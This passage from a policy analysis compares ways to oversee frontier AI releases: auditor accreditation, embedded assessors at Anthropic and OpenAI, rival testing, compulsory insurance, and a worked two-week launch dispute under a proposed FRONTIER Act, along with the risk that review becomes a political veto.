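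The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could win auditing business, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This conflict of interest is less worrying because their proposals for mandatory financial disclosure and waiting periods between jobs would restrict those organisations too.

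Resident assessors can see more than annual auditors because they can watch decisions as they happen. Since October 2026 six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. A delay of a few weeks could mean that a critical report comes out after the launch it concerns.

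Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the main objection to both arrangements when she told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. Supporters can answer that the testers are already at work, while the bills are not close to passing. What the testers learn about a laboratory would also help Congress write a better law.

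Musk has proposed that competitors test each other's models. In July he suggested giving rivals a week or two of early access, with the government acting only if a company had flagged a problem that the developer was not addressing. In September he said that leading Chinese companies should take part too. Few people are better able to examine a frontier model than those who have just built one, and rivals have a strong incentive to look for faults. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, or to study the model for their own use. Because there are so few companies, each would soon be reviewing a firm that had reviewed it, and might prefer to be lenient. Rivals could still provide useful warnings if someone else decided which ones to believe.

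### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire a verifier. An insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer properly and charge more for a dangerous model.

The possible losses from an AI disaster are far larger than private insurers are likely to cover. Thomas notes that they offer American nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, and the government provides a further layer above that. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has almost no reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Suppose an insurer sold a $500 million policy on the model in the earlier example. A three-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%, which would lower the insurer's expected payout from $15 million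 to $5 million. The insurer could offer the developer a discount of up to $10 million for waiting, but waiting would cost the developer $1.5 billion.

Supporters could reply that insurers can refuse cover as well as raise its price. If cover were compulsory, a developer refused by every insurer could not release its model. That would be a powerful check, but it would give private companies the final say over a public risk. Thomas also argues that cybersecurity insurers have mostly improved basic precautions, such as prompt software updates, and have had trouble judging complicated risks. Insurance therefore looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms, which insurers can price from experience. Freedman and Hadfield expect this insurance market to grow once independent verifiers can give insurers trustworthy information.

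### A disagreement two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 15. On March 1, an outside tester concludes that the model can give dangerous help with making a pathogen, which would put it over the threshold in the developer's framework. The developer's staff disagree because they think the tester counted as dangerous some answers that sound expert but would fail in a laboratory.

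If the tester is a resident assessor, the developer decides whether to launch. It may delay out of caution or fear of embarrassment, but it can also go ahead on March 15. The public learns of the disagreement if the assessor publishes a report, which may be redacted or come out after the launch.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the result depends on whether the tester, now an IVO, thinks a catastrophe is imminent. In the middle column below, the secretary acts on March 8, and the next day the developer asks for a hearing. The other dates follow from the bill's deadlines.

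| Date | The IVO considers the danger imminent | The IVO considers it serious but not imminent |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Last day to refer the case to the commerce secretary | – |
| March 8 | The secretary issues a provisional order against release | Last day for the IVO's special report to the government and the developer |
| March 15 | The launch cannot go ahead | The developer's reply is due, and it can launch |
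| March 22 | – | The IVO's opinion on the reply is due |
| March 29 | – | The government receives the reply and the opinion |
| April 8 | The secretary's ruling is due, and may lead to a final order of up to 90 days | – |

The right-hand column shows a gap in the bill. The developer could release the model on the day its answer was due, two weeks before the government had to receive that answer. If the developer's own framework ruled out such a release, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce it, but the court would then have to settle the technical dispute. A short automatic pause whenever an IVO withdrew its approval would close the gap.

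At launch, the developer would have to publish its own risk assessments and say how far it had used outside testers. The bill doesn't require the IVO's special report to be published, so the public might not learn of the disagreement until the next regular report, months later. If the secretary blocked the model, Congress would receive the provisional order within three days, but only a final order would have to be made public.

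A supervised industry body would have received the model by mid-February if the developer had used Hassabis's full 30 days. Under a rule Thomas describes for this kind of case, a model that scores above a set level on a biological risk test needs further tests before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The body would decide whether the results were adequate, and could suspend the model and fine a developer that released it anyway. The developer could appeal to the body, then to the supervising agency and then to a court. Neither plan sets a deadline for appeals, so a dispute that began in March could last well into the summer. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing unclassified ratings, sending detailed findings to the developer and keeping the most dangerous information secret.

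The industry body has the advantage of deciding in advance what a score means. The two sides could still argue about whether the test was good, but the developer could not change the threshold after seeing the result.

### Whether review would become a political veto

Some people would accept expert review but fear that a president would use it to reward friends and punish critics. The June order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline makes this fear more than theoretical. Hadfield observed at the time that the country had no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

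The July FRONTIER Act includes safeguards against abuse. The commerce secretary would have to explain a final order in writing and show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported it. The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, to use any other procedure to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Such a law would have made the June order much harder to justify, although officials could still have cited a different reason, such as espionage.

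Other parts of the bill could also let politics influence decisions. The secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would have to consult the department's head of AI security but could ignore the advice. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a determined secretary could apply it to many capable models. A court could not normally review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. A provisional order can last 45 days, which would cost a developer about $750 million at the rate in the earlier example. A purely political order would be harder to issue if the head of AI security had to agree to each order and was protected from dismissal. The June draft, as Hadfield described it, was more cautious because an attorney general would have had to ask a court to block a model.

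Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, an administration that disliked a company could block its model by doing nothing, and would not have to give a reason. The model would stay off the market until an official approved it, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless an official acts. Congress could make approval automatic after a deadline, but developers would then have an incentive to answer the testers' questions slowly. The countdown would therefore have to pause whenever the agency was waiting for the company.
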